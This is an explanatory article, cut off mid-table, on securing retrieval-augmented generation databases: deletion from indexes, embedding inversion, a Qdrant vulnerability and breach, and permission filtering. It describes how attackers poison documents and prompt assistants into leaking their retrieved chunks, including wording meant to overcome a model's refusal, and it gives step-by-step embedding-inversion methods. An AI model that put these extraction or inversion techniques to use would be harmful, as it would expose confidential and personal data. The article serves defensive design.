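# Security of retrieval databases: access control, verifiable deletion and filtering of poisoned documents

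## What a retrieval database holds and who can reach it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection and gives the best matches to a language model along with the user's question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit the method to Facebook's AI research group, which introduced it in 2020. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, so it lacks recent events and a company's private files. A RAG system supplies both when a question is asked. The collection, or knowledge base, can be anything from a copy of Wikipedia to a hospital's patient notes. It usually sits in a vector database, which stores each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

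A hypothetical pump manufacturer has a knowledge base of 1,000,000 chunks, which are passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. They come from manuals, contracts, personnel files and safety reports. A contractor who services the machines may read 20,000 of the chunks, or 2%. Suppliers can upload data sheets to a shared folder, and the company's software adds everything in that folder to the knowledge base every night. A former employee, who was hurt two years ago when someone opened a pressurized pump, has asked the company to erase her personal data. Her name appears in a six-page accident report that only the safety and personnel departments may read.

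### From document to answer

The accident report enters the system through ingestion software, which cuts it into perhaps a dozen chunks. Chunk size is a compromise, as Mu and colleagues explain, because chunks that are too large obscure the main point and chunks that are too small break up the meaning. Cutting can also separate text from its access restriction. If the words "safety and personnel only" stand at the top of page one, they end up in the first chunk, and the other chunks lack the restriction unless the software copies it into their metadata.

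An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives default lengths of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers for the company's two main models. At four bytes per number, a million embeddings of the shorter kind take up about 6.1 gigabytes, so the whole archive's embeddings fit on a cheap memory stick.

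The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. Suppose a question has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and a chunk has (2, 1, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each vector has length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A second chunk with the embedding (2, −2, 1) gives 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so its similarity to the question is 0. A value of 1 means two vectors point the same way. OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the similarity is just the top.

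When somebody asks a question, the system embeds it with the same model and finds the k most similar chunks (the top-k), where k is a small number such as 5 or 10. Some systems fetch a longer list and improve its order with a second model, called a reranker. The software then pastes the chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model uses it to write an answer. In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) describe retrieval and generation as functions. The retriever R takes the question q and the knowledge base D and returns the top-k documents, and the generator G takes q and those documents and returns the answer.

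### The HNSW index

Comparing the question with all million embeddings would give the exact top-k, but the computation grows in proportion to the collection, so most large systems accept a close approximation. Malkov and Yashunin (2016) proposed one of the most widely used structures for this, the Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) index, in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*.

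Each embedding is a node with links to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every node, and each layer above it contains a random sample of the layer below, joined by longer links. A search starts at the top and moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question. When no neighbour is closer than the current node, the search drops down a layer and continues. If each new node makes 16 links per layer and the other settings follow Malkov and Yashunin's advice, about one node in 16 also appears on the next layer up. The pump manufacturer's index would then have a million nodes on the bottom layer, about 62,500 on the second, 3,900 on the third, 240 on the fourth and 15 on the fifth. The links typically add 60 to 450 bytes per node, far less than the embedding's 6,144 bytes.

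A graph of six nodes is enough to show the mechanism. Each embedding here is a single number and each node has two links, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Node | Embedding | Links stored with the node |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B, C |
| B | 2 | A, C |
| C | 4 | B, D |
| D | 6 | C, E |
| E | 8 | D, F |
| F | 9 | E, D |

An upper layer holds only A and C, with a link between them. Suppose the question's embedding is 8.8. The search starts at A, moves to C, finds nothing closer on that layer and drops to the bottom. There it moves from C through D and E to F, the correct answer, and stops because both of F's neighbours are further away.

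If D is removed, the links to it from C, E and F have to be found, but D's own record lists only C and E. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, trace this difficulty to graph indexes storing only outgoing links to save space. Finding every incoming link requires either scanning the whole graph or maintaining a second set of lists, which doubles the bookkeeping. In their test on a million vectors, two existing repair methods found on average only 42% and 66% of a removed node's incoming links.

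Deleting D also leaves C with a link only to B, so a search that starts at A can never reach E or F, although neither was deleted. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) documents a related fault, in which HNSW's own routine for overwriting old nodes leaves other nodes with no incoming links, so searches stop finding them. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) points out that HNSW came with a procedure for insertion but none for deletion. The common practice is therefore to leave D in the graph and mark it so that searches never return it (soft deletion). If D is a chunk of the accident report, the former employee's data remains in the graph.

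### The copies

By this point the report exists in many more places than the folder it came from.

| Where | What it holds of the accident report |
|---|---|
| Chunk text | The full wording, in about a dozen pieces |
| Embeddings | A numerical version of each piece |
| Metadata | File name, author, date, department, access group |
| Index | Links from each piece to the chunks most like it |
| Replicas | Complete copies on other machines, for speed and in case of failure |
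| Backups | Complete copies as they stood on a given date |
| Caches | Earlier answers that drew on the report, kept for reuse |
| Query logs | Questions about the accident, the chunks retrieved and often the answers |
| Summaries and memory | Condensed versions, and facts kept from earlier conversations |

Loading the document creates the copies in the upper rows. The caches, logs and summaries accumulate as people use the system, and they are easier to overlook. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, single out the semantic cache, which stores question-and-answer pairs and reuses an answer when a similar question comes in. If a safety officer asks about the accident in the morning and the contractor asks something similar in the afternoon, the cache may give the contractor the answer written for the officer. Because the system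 runs no search for the contractor, it also skips any check attached to the search. Each kind of copy also has its own lifetime. In Darapaneni and colleagues' sample policy for an insurer, cached answers last seven days, conversation history 30 days and long-term memory 180 days, with renewal on use.

The firm that runs the language model may also hold a copy outside the company, in a short-term cache of recent prompts. The customer cannot inspect or empty this cache and can control it only through the contract.

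### Who can reach it

Every employee whose files the ingestion software collects can write to the knowledge base, and in this case so can every supplier. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats an attacker who can add documents, but not read or delete any, as the realistic case for an attack on the document collection, and a supplier with an upload folder fits that description. Such a person could plant a poisoned document, written so that the system retrieves it and gives a false answer. An outdated data sheet uploaded in good faith can also produce a wrong answer about a safe pressure. The search software will not catch either document. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that a library such as FAISS, a widely used program for vector search, does not track who owns a document or who may add one, and leaves both to the system around it.

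Developers with a database key, engineers who handle backups, and anyone who has stolen a key or a backup can read the stored data directly, without querying the assistant. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) distinguishes the insider with access to backups from the outsider with stolen credentials. Both can read the raw vectors, but only the insider can also add documents. The provider of a rented embedding model can also read the data, because the company renting it sends the provider the text of every chunk and question.

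Administrators can do all of this and can also change the rules. An administrator might give a group too much access by mistake, switch off logging, or restore an old backup containing a record that the company had erased. Wanger compared the documentation of seven vector stores and found that the five purpose-built databases all offer logins, roles and encrypted connections. Access logging is standard in two of them (Pinecone and Weaviate), off by default in two (Qdrant and Milvus) and absent in one (Chroma). None of the seven checks whether somebody has altered an embedding after it was stored. Wanger is promoting a signing scheme to fill that gap, but anyone can look up which features are built in.

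Some people, like the contractor, can only ask questions and receive answers. A patient questioner can still try to work out whether a certain document exists or get the system to reveal its contents. How much they can learn depends on what they already have. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the system's internals and their prior knowledge of its data. A contractor who heard about the accident in the canteen can ask much more specific questions than a stranger.

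One person can hold several of these roles, and the combination can be more dangerous than each role alone. A supplier who also has an account on the assistant can upload a document, ask the question it was meant to influence, and revise the document until the answer changes. The former employee, by contrast, cannot write to the database, read it or question the assistant, so she has to rely on the company's word about what happened to her data.

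### Why the store attracts attackers

The database combines material that used to be kept in separate folders with separate permissions. In Wanger's view, compromising the vector store now amounts to compromising the documents behind it. An attacker who stole only the embeddings could still do much of the damage, because embedding inversion can recover a good part of the text from them.

The store is searched by relevance. Neither the cosine formula, which takes two vectors, nor the retriever function R takes the asker's identity as an input. If the contractor asks how to isolate the pump on line 3 before opening it, the top result may well be the accident report, which describes what happened when someone failed to do so. If the 2% of chunks he is permitted to read were spread evenly through the results, a top-10 would contain on average 0.2 permitted chunks and 9.8 forbidden ones. In practice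 the mix would be better, because his questions will mostly concern the manuals he is allowed to use, but the ranking doesn't guarantee this, so any restriction has to come from a separate control.

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) observes that designers often assume the document collection is trustworthy. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that the step which assembles the prompt treats all retrieved text alike. A supplier's data sheet therefore has the same standing as the company's own safety manual, and an attacker doesn't need to alter the model or the user's question. This point is central to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Of the 64 attack studies they collected, 42 work mainly by planting content before the search, while only 4 of the 56 defence studies work mainly at that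 stage.

Those figures count papers, and there is less evidence on real incidents. OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* ranked this kind of database eighth. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents, and the category now ranks ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking probably understates the problem, because the categories overlap. A confidential chunk that appears in an answer could also count as disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second, and a hostile instruction in a retrieved document could count as prompt injection, which ranks first.

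## What can leak from the store

An attacker can get data out of a retrieval database by copying its storage, by breaking into the server or the company that hosts it, or by asking the assistant questions. Few people have the access needed for the first two, but anyone with an account can try to extract data by questioning the assistant.

Most vector databases keep the chunk text next to the embedding, so a thief often needs no special technique to read it. Anyone who steals a backup of the pump manufacturer's database can read the accident report. Some companies therefore keep the text in a separate system and give the vector database only the embeddings. An attacker may still be able to reconstruct a text from its embedding, a technique called embedding inversion, which undermines these companies' assumption that nobody can read a list of 1,536 numbers.

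### From a stolen embedding back to the text

Early inversion attacks, which reconstruct text from its embeddings, recovered words but not their order. Song and Raghunathan recovered 50–70% of a sentence's words in 2020, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), which extends inversion to indexes of page images. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) recovered whole passages word for word with a method called Vec2Text.

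Vec2Text relies on the fact that an attacker who can't run an embedding model backwards can usually still run it forwards. If e is the stolen embedding and φ is the embedding model, the attacker wants the text x whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every possible text would take too long, so the attacker trains one language model to make good guesses and a second to improve them.

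1. The attacker embeds a large public collection with the victim's embedding model. Morris and colleagues used 5 million passages for one of their models, and at 2023 prices embedding that many with OpenAI's model cost about $35.
2. A language model trained on these pairs takes the stolen embedding and writes a first guess.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
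4. The second model takes both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, up to 50 times in the 2023 experiments, and can carry several candidates forward at once.

Suppose the stolen embedding is (1, 2, 2) and belongs to a sentence in the accident report. With invented three-number embeddings, the loop might run like this:

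| Round | Guess | Its embedding | Stolen minus guess | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A worker repaired the pump | (2, 1, 2) | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.89 |
| 2 | A worker opened the pump | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.95 |
| 3 | A worker opened the pressurized pump | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

The fourth column gives the corrector a direction as well as a score. If the similarity is exactly 1, the attacker can be confident of having the original text, because two different texts very rarely have the same embedding.

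Repeated correction accounts for nearly all of the method's accuracy in reconstructing text from embeddings. Morris and colleagues tested it on 32-token passages from Wikipedia (a token is a word or part of a word, so 32 tokens is roughly two dozen words), embedded with GTR-base, a freely available model. The first guess was never exactly right, but 40% of the reconstructions matched exactly after 20 rounds of correction, and 92% did after 50 rounds with several candidates.

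Longer texts are harder to reconstruct. For OpenAI's older model ada-002, the same attack recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. Exact matching is a strict measure, though, and the 81-token reconstructions still scored 84 out of 100 on word overlap (F1, which combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of original words found). A reconstruction with a few wrong prepositions can still reveal what happened to an employee.

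Names matter more for privacy, and the attack recovered most of them. Morris and colleagues tested it on clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with fake ones. It recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. Some of the wrong names were close, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the work and largely confirmed it, with 94% exact matches on the Wikipedia passages, though their results on several unfamiliar collections were clearly worse than the original ones. They also found that an inversion model does best on texts of the length it was trained on. The 32-token model for ada-002 was never released, so they had to use the 128-token version on 32-token passages, and got 4.8% exact matches compared with 60.9% in the original work. This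 length mismatch is weak protection, because an attacker who knows or guesses the chunk size can train a model for it.

The replication included passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. The ada-002 attack recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. Each password was embedded alone, so the figures don't apply directly to a password in a page of setup instructions. They are still a good reason to remove credentials from documents before embedding.

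Newer commercial models are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text against Mistral's mistral-embed and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose embeddings have 1,536 numbers, the size assumed for the pump manufacturer. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. OpenAI's model had the highest exact-match rate in every category, and Mistral's came second. Health-related instructions were the easiest to recover exactly, at 47.4% for OpenAI and 31.6% for Mistral, possibly because so many of them start with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of". These texts are prompts about health, so the 47.4% is not a recovery rate for patient records.

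| Attack | Embedding model | Text | Length | Exact matches | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92% | 99 |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Clinical notes | 32 tokens | 26% | 81 |
| Morris and colleagues | ada-002 | Web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| Morris and colleagues | ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8% | 84 |
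| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions | 60–80 characters | 47.4% | Not reported |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 60–80 characters | 24.5% | Not reported |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia passages | 60–80 characters | 14.4% | Not reported |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | Short code snippets | 60–80 characters | 9.8% | Not reported |

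The 2026 figures look lower than the 2023 ones partly because Elaasar and Lopes ran an attack that used less computation, with at most five rounds of correction and a single candidate. The 2026 figures are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could recover.

All of these texts are shorter than a typical chunk. Six pages cut into a dozen chunks makes half a page each, perhaps 250 words or more than 300 tokens, and the longest passages in the 2023 tests had 128 tokens. These methods therefore seem unlikely to reproduce a whole chunk word for word from its embedding alone, but they could much more plausibly recover the subject, some names and many of the words. For an accident report, even that would be a harmful leak.

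### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2Text needs a separate inversion model for every embedding model, and training one for OpenAI's embedding model took Elaasar and Lopes about 60 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that avoids this step. An ordinary language model writes a text word by word, and at each word ZSinvert keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then searches again among paraphrases of the best result, and a small correction model corrects the wording. The correction model took ten minutes to train on output from one embedding model, and it also improved results on three others.

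ZSinvert is less exact than Vec2Text, but its output degrades less as texts get longer. Its word overlap stayed between 48 and 53 for passages of 16 to 128 tokens. When ZSinvert reconstructed the opening lines of Enron emails, GPT-4 classified 82–92% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original. The test was lenient because any leaked information counted. But one garbled reconstruction revealed that the recipient had been promoted to MD, which a company might want to keep private.

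Inverting each email's embedding took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, inverting all of the pump manufacturer's million embeddings would take 347 days, or three and a half days on a hundred processors. A thief interested in one topic can embed a phrase such as "workplace injury", rank the stolen embeddings by similarity to it, and invert the top dozen in six minutes.

Other methods reduce the preparation an attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model and then learns a linear conversion from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text (2026) skips the training and adjusts its conversion while it searches. According to the same comparison, every reconstruction attack it covers needs either access to the victim's embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings.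 An attacker can get access to a commercial model by opening a paid account.

Keeping the choice of model secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can translate embeddings from one model's space into another's without any matching pairs to learn from. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this with a method called vec2vec. Between some pairs of models, the translated embeddings reached a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the real ones. They also kept enough meaning for the researchers to infer attributes of tweets and medical records.

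### Noise and rounding

If inversion depends on fine detail in the numbers, a defender can try to blur that detail while keeping the rough position that search needs. Morris and colleagues tested this by adding a small random number to each entry of the embedding. Noise at a level of 0.01 looked like an effective defense, because it reduced search quality by only 2% while cutting Vec2Text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value.

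The protection from added noise didn't last. Zhang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on embeddings with the same amount of noise and got almost the same word overlap as with very little noise. Ten times as much noise reduced the overlap by about half for one of the four models and by 30–40% for the others, but it also stopped search from working. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack designed for embeddings protected by noise.

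Rounding the embeddings is simpler. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits, which would also cut the pump manufacturer's embeddings from 6,144 bytes each to 1,536. Search quality barely changed on any of five collections. Vec2Text's reconstruction score (BLEU, a 0–100 measure of matching word sequences) fell from 59 to 19 on one collection and from 36 to 27 on another. But they used inversion models that others had trained on unrounded embeddings. A real attacker could train on rounded ones, and the experiment does not show how much protection would remain. Rounding is worth using to save storage, but it should not be counted as a privacy control.

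It is safer to give embeddings the same access rules, backup protection and retention periods as the text they came from, as both Morris and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues recommend in substance. This includes embeddings left in the index after a soft deletion, because inversion works just as well on them. Encrypting the vectors would stop a thief who lacks the key, but it makes them harder to search.

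### Open servers and a flaw in Qdrant

Some servers answer anyone who connects, so an attacker doesn't have to steal anything first. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2%, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, the usual way to require a login on the web. The survey covers AI endpoints in general, so it doesn't show how many vector databases are open, and some of the other endpoints may check credentials in another way. Even so, it suggests that people often put AI software online without the most basic protection. All five purpose-built databases in Wanger's comparison offer logins, so when one is open, it is usually because somebody left them off.

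A login also protects data only if the software enforces it correctly. Qdrant, a widely used open-source vector database, had a flaw that let a caller choose the file to which the server wrote its log. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25628 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker with read-only access could use this to append data to arbitrary files. The flaw affected versions from 1.9.3 until 1.16.0, which fixed it.

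MITRE's *Qdrant affected by arbitrary file write via `/logger` endpoint* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 8.6 out of 10. The score is based on an attack that is difficult to carry out but could seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability, with damage that could spread beyond Qdrant.

The pump manufacturer might give its chat application a read-only key, expecting that a thief who stole it could read the database but not change anything. On an unpatched server, the thief could also make changes. An administrator should check that the version is at least 1.16.0, keep the server's management functions off the public internet, and guard read-only keys almost as carefully as the others.

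### The Qdrant Cloud breach

A company that rents its database also depends on the provider's security. In late November 2026, intruders broke into the cloud service that Qdrant's German parent company runs on Amazon, Google and Microsoft infrastructure. The fullest account is *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the notice that the company sent to customers. The report is second-hand, and the investigation was still under way when it appeared on 6 December.

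The intruders used stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate its internal operations. Programs use such credentials to log in to other programs with no person present, so a second factor like a code on a phone usually doesn't protect them. The credentials gave the intruders administrative rights in part of the system that manages the cloud service. There they found more credentials, which gave them access to the systems running customers' databases. Qdrant has not explained how the original theft happened.

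Qdrant's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 3 December, days after the intruders had arrived. The intruders were still interfering that day, when a change to database credentials disrupted the web console, the cloud's programming interface and software image downloads for hybrid installations from 15:10 to 15:55 UTC. In hybrid installations, customers run the database on their own machines but manage it through Qdrant's cloud. Service returned after Qdrant reset the compromised credentials. The company also revoked access rights, tightened network restrictions and expanded its logging.

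About four hours after the disruption, Qdrant announced maintenance in six Microsoft Azure regions, according to a copy of the notice in outages.live's *Qdrant Cloud* (2026). On 6 December, Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced urgent work in one of those regions, Southeast Asia, where each database would be offline for about 30 minutes while the company replaced the underlying machines. Later that day, Qdrant announced the same work for Germany West Central and East US, with up to an hour offline in each. Qdrant did not mention the breach in any of these notices. Replacing machines would be a sensible response to intruders with administrative access, but the connection is an inference from the timing.

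The intruders may have been able to reach everything in customers' databases. They also had credentials to read the directory of Qdrant Cloud users. Because Qdrant kept no log of such reads, it can't rule out that they copied customers' names and email addresses. According to Antipov, the company has confirmed the administrative access but has not established that anyone took data from customers' databases. The number of customers affected, the identity of the intruders and the effect on the different types of installation are also unknown.

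If the pump manufacturer were a Qdrant customer, it would have to plan for the possibility that somebody had read all million chunks. Its rule about the contractor's 2% would have made no difference, because an intruder with administrative rights doesn't go through the assistant. Ordinary disk encryption wouldn't have helped much either, since a running database decrypts its own data. Qdrant advised customers to replace their access keys, check their logs for strange connections and look for unexpected changes to their data. The last check is easy to skip, but an intruder with write access could have planted documents.

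### Extracting chunks through the chat window

The contractor can only type questions, but each question puts ten chunks into the prompt, and the language model can repeat what is in its prompt. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can prompt a model until it leaks its retrieval database. Of the 64 attack studies in Xu and colleagues' survey, 16 mainly concern extracting or inferring protected content.

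To extract data, an attacker has to get the wanted chunks into the top-k and then get the model to reproduce them. SECRET, one of the attacks in the survey, combines a phrase that steers the search, an instruction to reveal the retrieved text, and wording meant to overcome the model's refusal. If the contractor names line 3 and the month of the accident, he has already done much of the steering.

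To copy a whole collection, an attacker must also avoid retrieving the same popular chunks repeatedly. RAGCRAWLER does this by following relations between the things it has already found. For example, if an answer mentions a valve supplier, it asks about the supplier, and that answer leads to a contract. IKEA, another attack in the survey, asks for knowledge indirectly and does not explicitly try to override the model's instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands is unlikely to detect it.

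The most effective control restricts what the search can return, before the model sees anything. If the search can return only the 20,000 chunks that the contractor may read, no prompt will get the accident report out of the model, provided that no cache or conversation memory brings it back in. Extraction of those 20,000 chunks is still a problem if he may consult the manuals but not take the whole set to a competitor.

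### Finding out whether a document is there

The existence of a document can itself be secret. A contractor who has a rough draft of an accident report, or knows its main facts, might want to learn whether the company kept the report. If a hospital has a collection of notes about a particular disease, learning that a patient's note is in it can reveal the diagnosis. Working out from the system's answers whether a document is in the store is called membership inference.

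Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that test whether a candidate document is in the store. One compares the document with the text that the system generates. Another, called IA, asks questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present. The attacker writes the questions from the document and counts how many the system answers correctly. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* reports that Naseh and colleagues used 30 natural-sounding questions per document for this in 2025.

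Suppose, using invented rates, that the assistant answers 80% of the questions correctly when the report is in the knowledge base, and 40% when it isn't, because other documents and lucky guesses supply some answers. A single correct answer is weak evidence that the report is present. Over 30 questions, though, the attacker expects 24 correct answers if the report is present and 12 if it isn't. If he concludes that it is present whenever he counts 19 or more, and if the questions are independent, he will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case. Each question on its own looks like something a curious employee might ask.

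Membership inference also has legitimate uses in privacy auditing and in tracing an answer to its source. Xu and colleagues list two methods that adapt it for these purposes, S-RAG and SMA.

### Defences against questions, and what they cost

Permission checks on the search stop both attacks on documents the asker is not allowed to see. The following controls are for attacks on documents the asker can access, and for systems with weak permission checks. Each control also hinders legitimate users.

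A limit on the number of questions works well against bulk copying. At ten chunks per question, copying a million chunks takes at least 100,000 questions, or 2,000 days at 50 questions a day. Copying the contractor's permitted 20,000 chunks would take 40 days. But an attacker could extract the dozen chunks of the accident report with two questions, and could run a 30-question membership test in a morning. Lowering the limit far enough to stop these attacks would make the assistant useless to a technician with a broken pump. An attacker with several accounts can also split the questions among them.

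Output checks compare the answer with the retrieved chunks and block it if it copies too much, for example if they share a run of 20 words. This catches a model that recites its prompt but misses paraphrases, and an indirect attack like IKEA works without exact wording. The check can also block answers that should be exact. When the contractor asks how to isolate a pump before opening it, the best answer may be the manual's own text, and making the model rephrase a safety procedure could do real harm. The company could exempt the manuals and apply the rule to personnel files, but it would then have another list to maintain.

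Membership probes, which test whether a document is in the store, can be detected because questions written from one document tend to resemble it far more than anything else in the collection. Mirabel, a detector built on this observation, looks for a query with one unusually close match and hides the matching document from the model, so that the answer no longer shows whether the document is present. However, a technician who asks about the torque setting of one particular valve may also produce a single close match. If 10 of 1,000 daily questions are probes, a detector that catches 90% of probes and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary questions would catch 9 probes and hide the best document from about 20 legitimate users. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on real questions before switching such a detector on.

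Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a guess about how attackers behave. The system adds randomness when it produces an answer, so that no single document can change the probabilities much. Formally, let D and D′ be two knowledge bases that differ in one document. A system M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of answers S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

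A smaller ε means more privacy. An attacker who initially thinks the report is as likely to be present as absent can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that it is there after seeing the output. That limit is 73% with ε = 1 and 52.5% with ε = 0.1. But privacy loss adds up over questions. Thirty answers at ε = 0.1 each come to ε = 3 under the standard way of adding them, which raises the limit to 95%. To keep the total privacy loss usefully low, a system must therefore limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer.

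The formula also limits how much a document can improve an answer. Suppose that only the accident report contains the pressure in the pump when it was opened, and that without the report the assistant would guess the right figure 1% of the time. With ε = 1, adding the report can raise this to at most 2.7%, so a safety officer entitled to the figure would almost never get it. If 50 manuals give the same pressure limit, the guarantee hardly restricts the answer, because it applies to the removal of one document, not all 50. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about patterns across many records, such as which pump model causes the most injuries. It is poorly suited to looking up a fact in a single file, which is what most people want from a company assistant.

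### Which control answers which route

| Route | Access needed | What the attacker can recover | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen database or backup | A copy of the storage | Full text, metadata and embeddings | Encrypted backups, with the keys kept elsewhere |
| Embedding inversion | Embeddings, and usually access to the same embedding model | Short texts, sometimes exactly; subject, names and many words of longer ones | The same protection for embeddings as for text |
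| Open server | A network connection | Whatever the server returns without a login | Logins switched on, and no public address |
| CVE-2026-25628 | A read-only key to an unpatched Qdrant server | Potentially confidential data, through changes to the server's files | Version 1.16.0 or later, and restricted keys |
| Breach of the provider | The provider's administrative credentials | Potentially every customer's data | Encryption with keys the provider doesn't hold; replacement of access keys after a breach |
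| Extraction by questions | An account on the assistant | Chunks that the search returns for that account | Permission checks on the search, then question limits and output checks |
| Membership inference | An account, and a candidate document or its main facts | Whether the document is in the knowledge base | Permission checks on the search, then probe detection or differential privacy |

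## Deciding who may retrieve which documents

The contractor should get answers from the 20,000 chunks he may read and from nothing else. The pump manufacturer already has rules that settle which chunks those are, because every folder in its file store has a list of the people and groups who may open it. Loading the files into a vector database often leaves that list behind. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define secure retrieval as a search whose results meet two conditions:

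{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here q is the question, u the user, d a document in the knowledge base D, θ a relevance threshold and P the access policy. An ordinary vector search checks only the relevance condition. Researchers have paid little attention to the access condition. Of the 19 defence studies that Xu and colleagues class under access control and confidentiality, only two enforce authorization. Most of the rest use added noise, encryption or a different system architecture.

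### Carrying permissions from the folder to the prompt

Keeping the permissions intact takes five steps.

1. During ingestion, the software reads each file's access list from the source system, including permissions that the file inherits from its folder. A file with no readable list stays out of the index.
2. The software copies the list to the metadata of every chunk, so all dozen chunks of the accident report carry the groups "safety" and "personnel".
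3. When somebody asks a question, the application passes that person's verified identity to the search. The identity has to come from the login system. If the language model supplies it, a user may be able to talk the model into supplying a different one.
4. The search applies the policy before the software builds the prompt. Telling the model to keep quiet about forbidden chunks is not an access control, because the model may repeat anything in its prompt.
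5. When a permission changes in the source system, the change goes to every chunk and every copy.

Storing groups on the chunks is better than storing the names of individuals. The application can then look up a user's groups when they ask a question, so somebody who leaves the safety department loses access without any change to the chunks. A change to the report's own access list must still be applied to all twelve chunks.

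Copying the permissions also copies any mistakes in them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows people only material they already have permission to view. But John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Finding a badly shared salary file used to take patience. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that corporate systems relied on this friction and that agents don't get tired. Only 43% of organizations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, according to a Syskit study covered by Poireault (2026) in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*. A sensible first step is to list everything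 the whole company can open and search it for words like "salary" and "dismissal".

### Roles and attributes

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator grants permissions to roles and assigns people to roles. Someone with several roles may read any document that at least one of those roles permits. RBAC suits an accident report that only the safety and personnel roles may open.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) grants or denies access based on facts about the user, the document and sometimes the request. Suppose the contractor may read manuals only for machines that he currently services, and only until his contract ends. Under RBAC the company would need a role for every contract. An ABAC rule can compare the machine numbers in the contract with the machine number on the chunk, and check that the contract has not ended. However, it is harder to find out who can read a given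 report, because an auditor has to evaluate the rule for every user. Arceo and Narsing also warn that policies become harder to manage as tenants, roles and types of resource multiply.

Under either model, the safe default is to deny access unless a rule permits it. The search can apply a rule only if the chunk's metadata contains the facts the rule needs, so a company should settle its policy before it ingests a large collection.

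### What is left after filtering

Most systems use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the search does | Storage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
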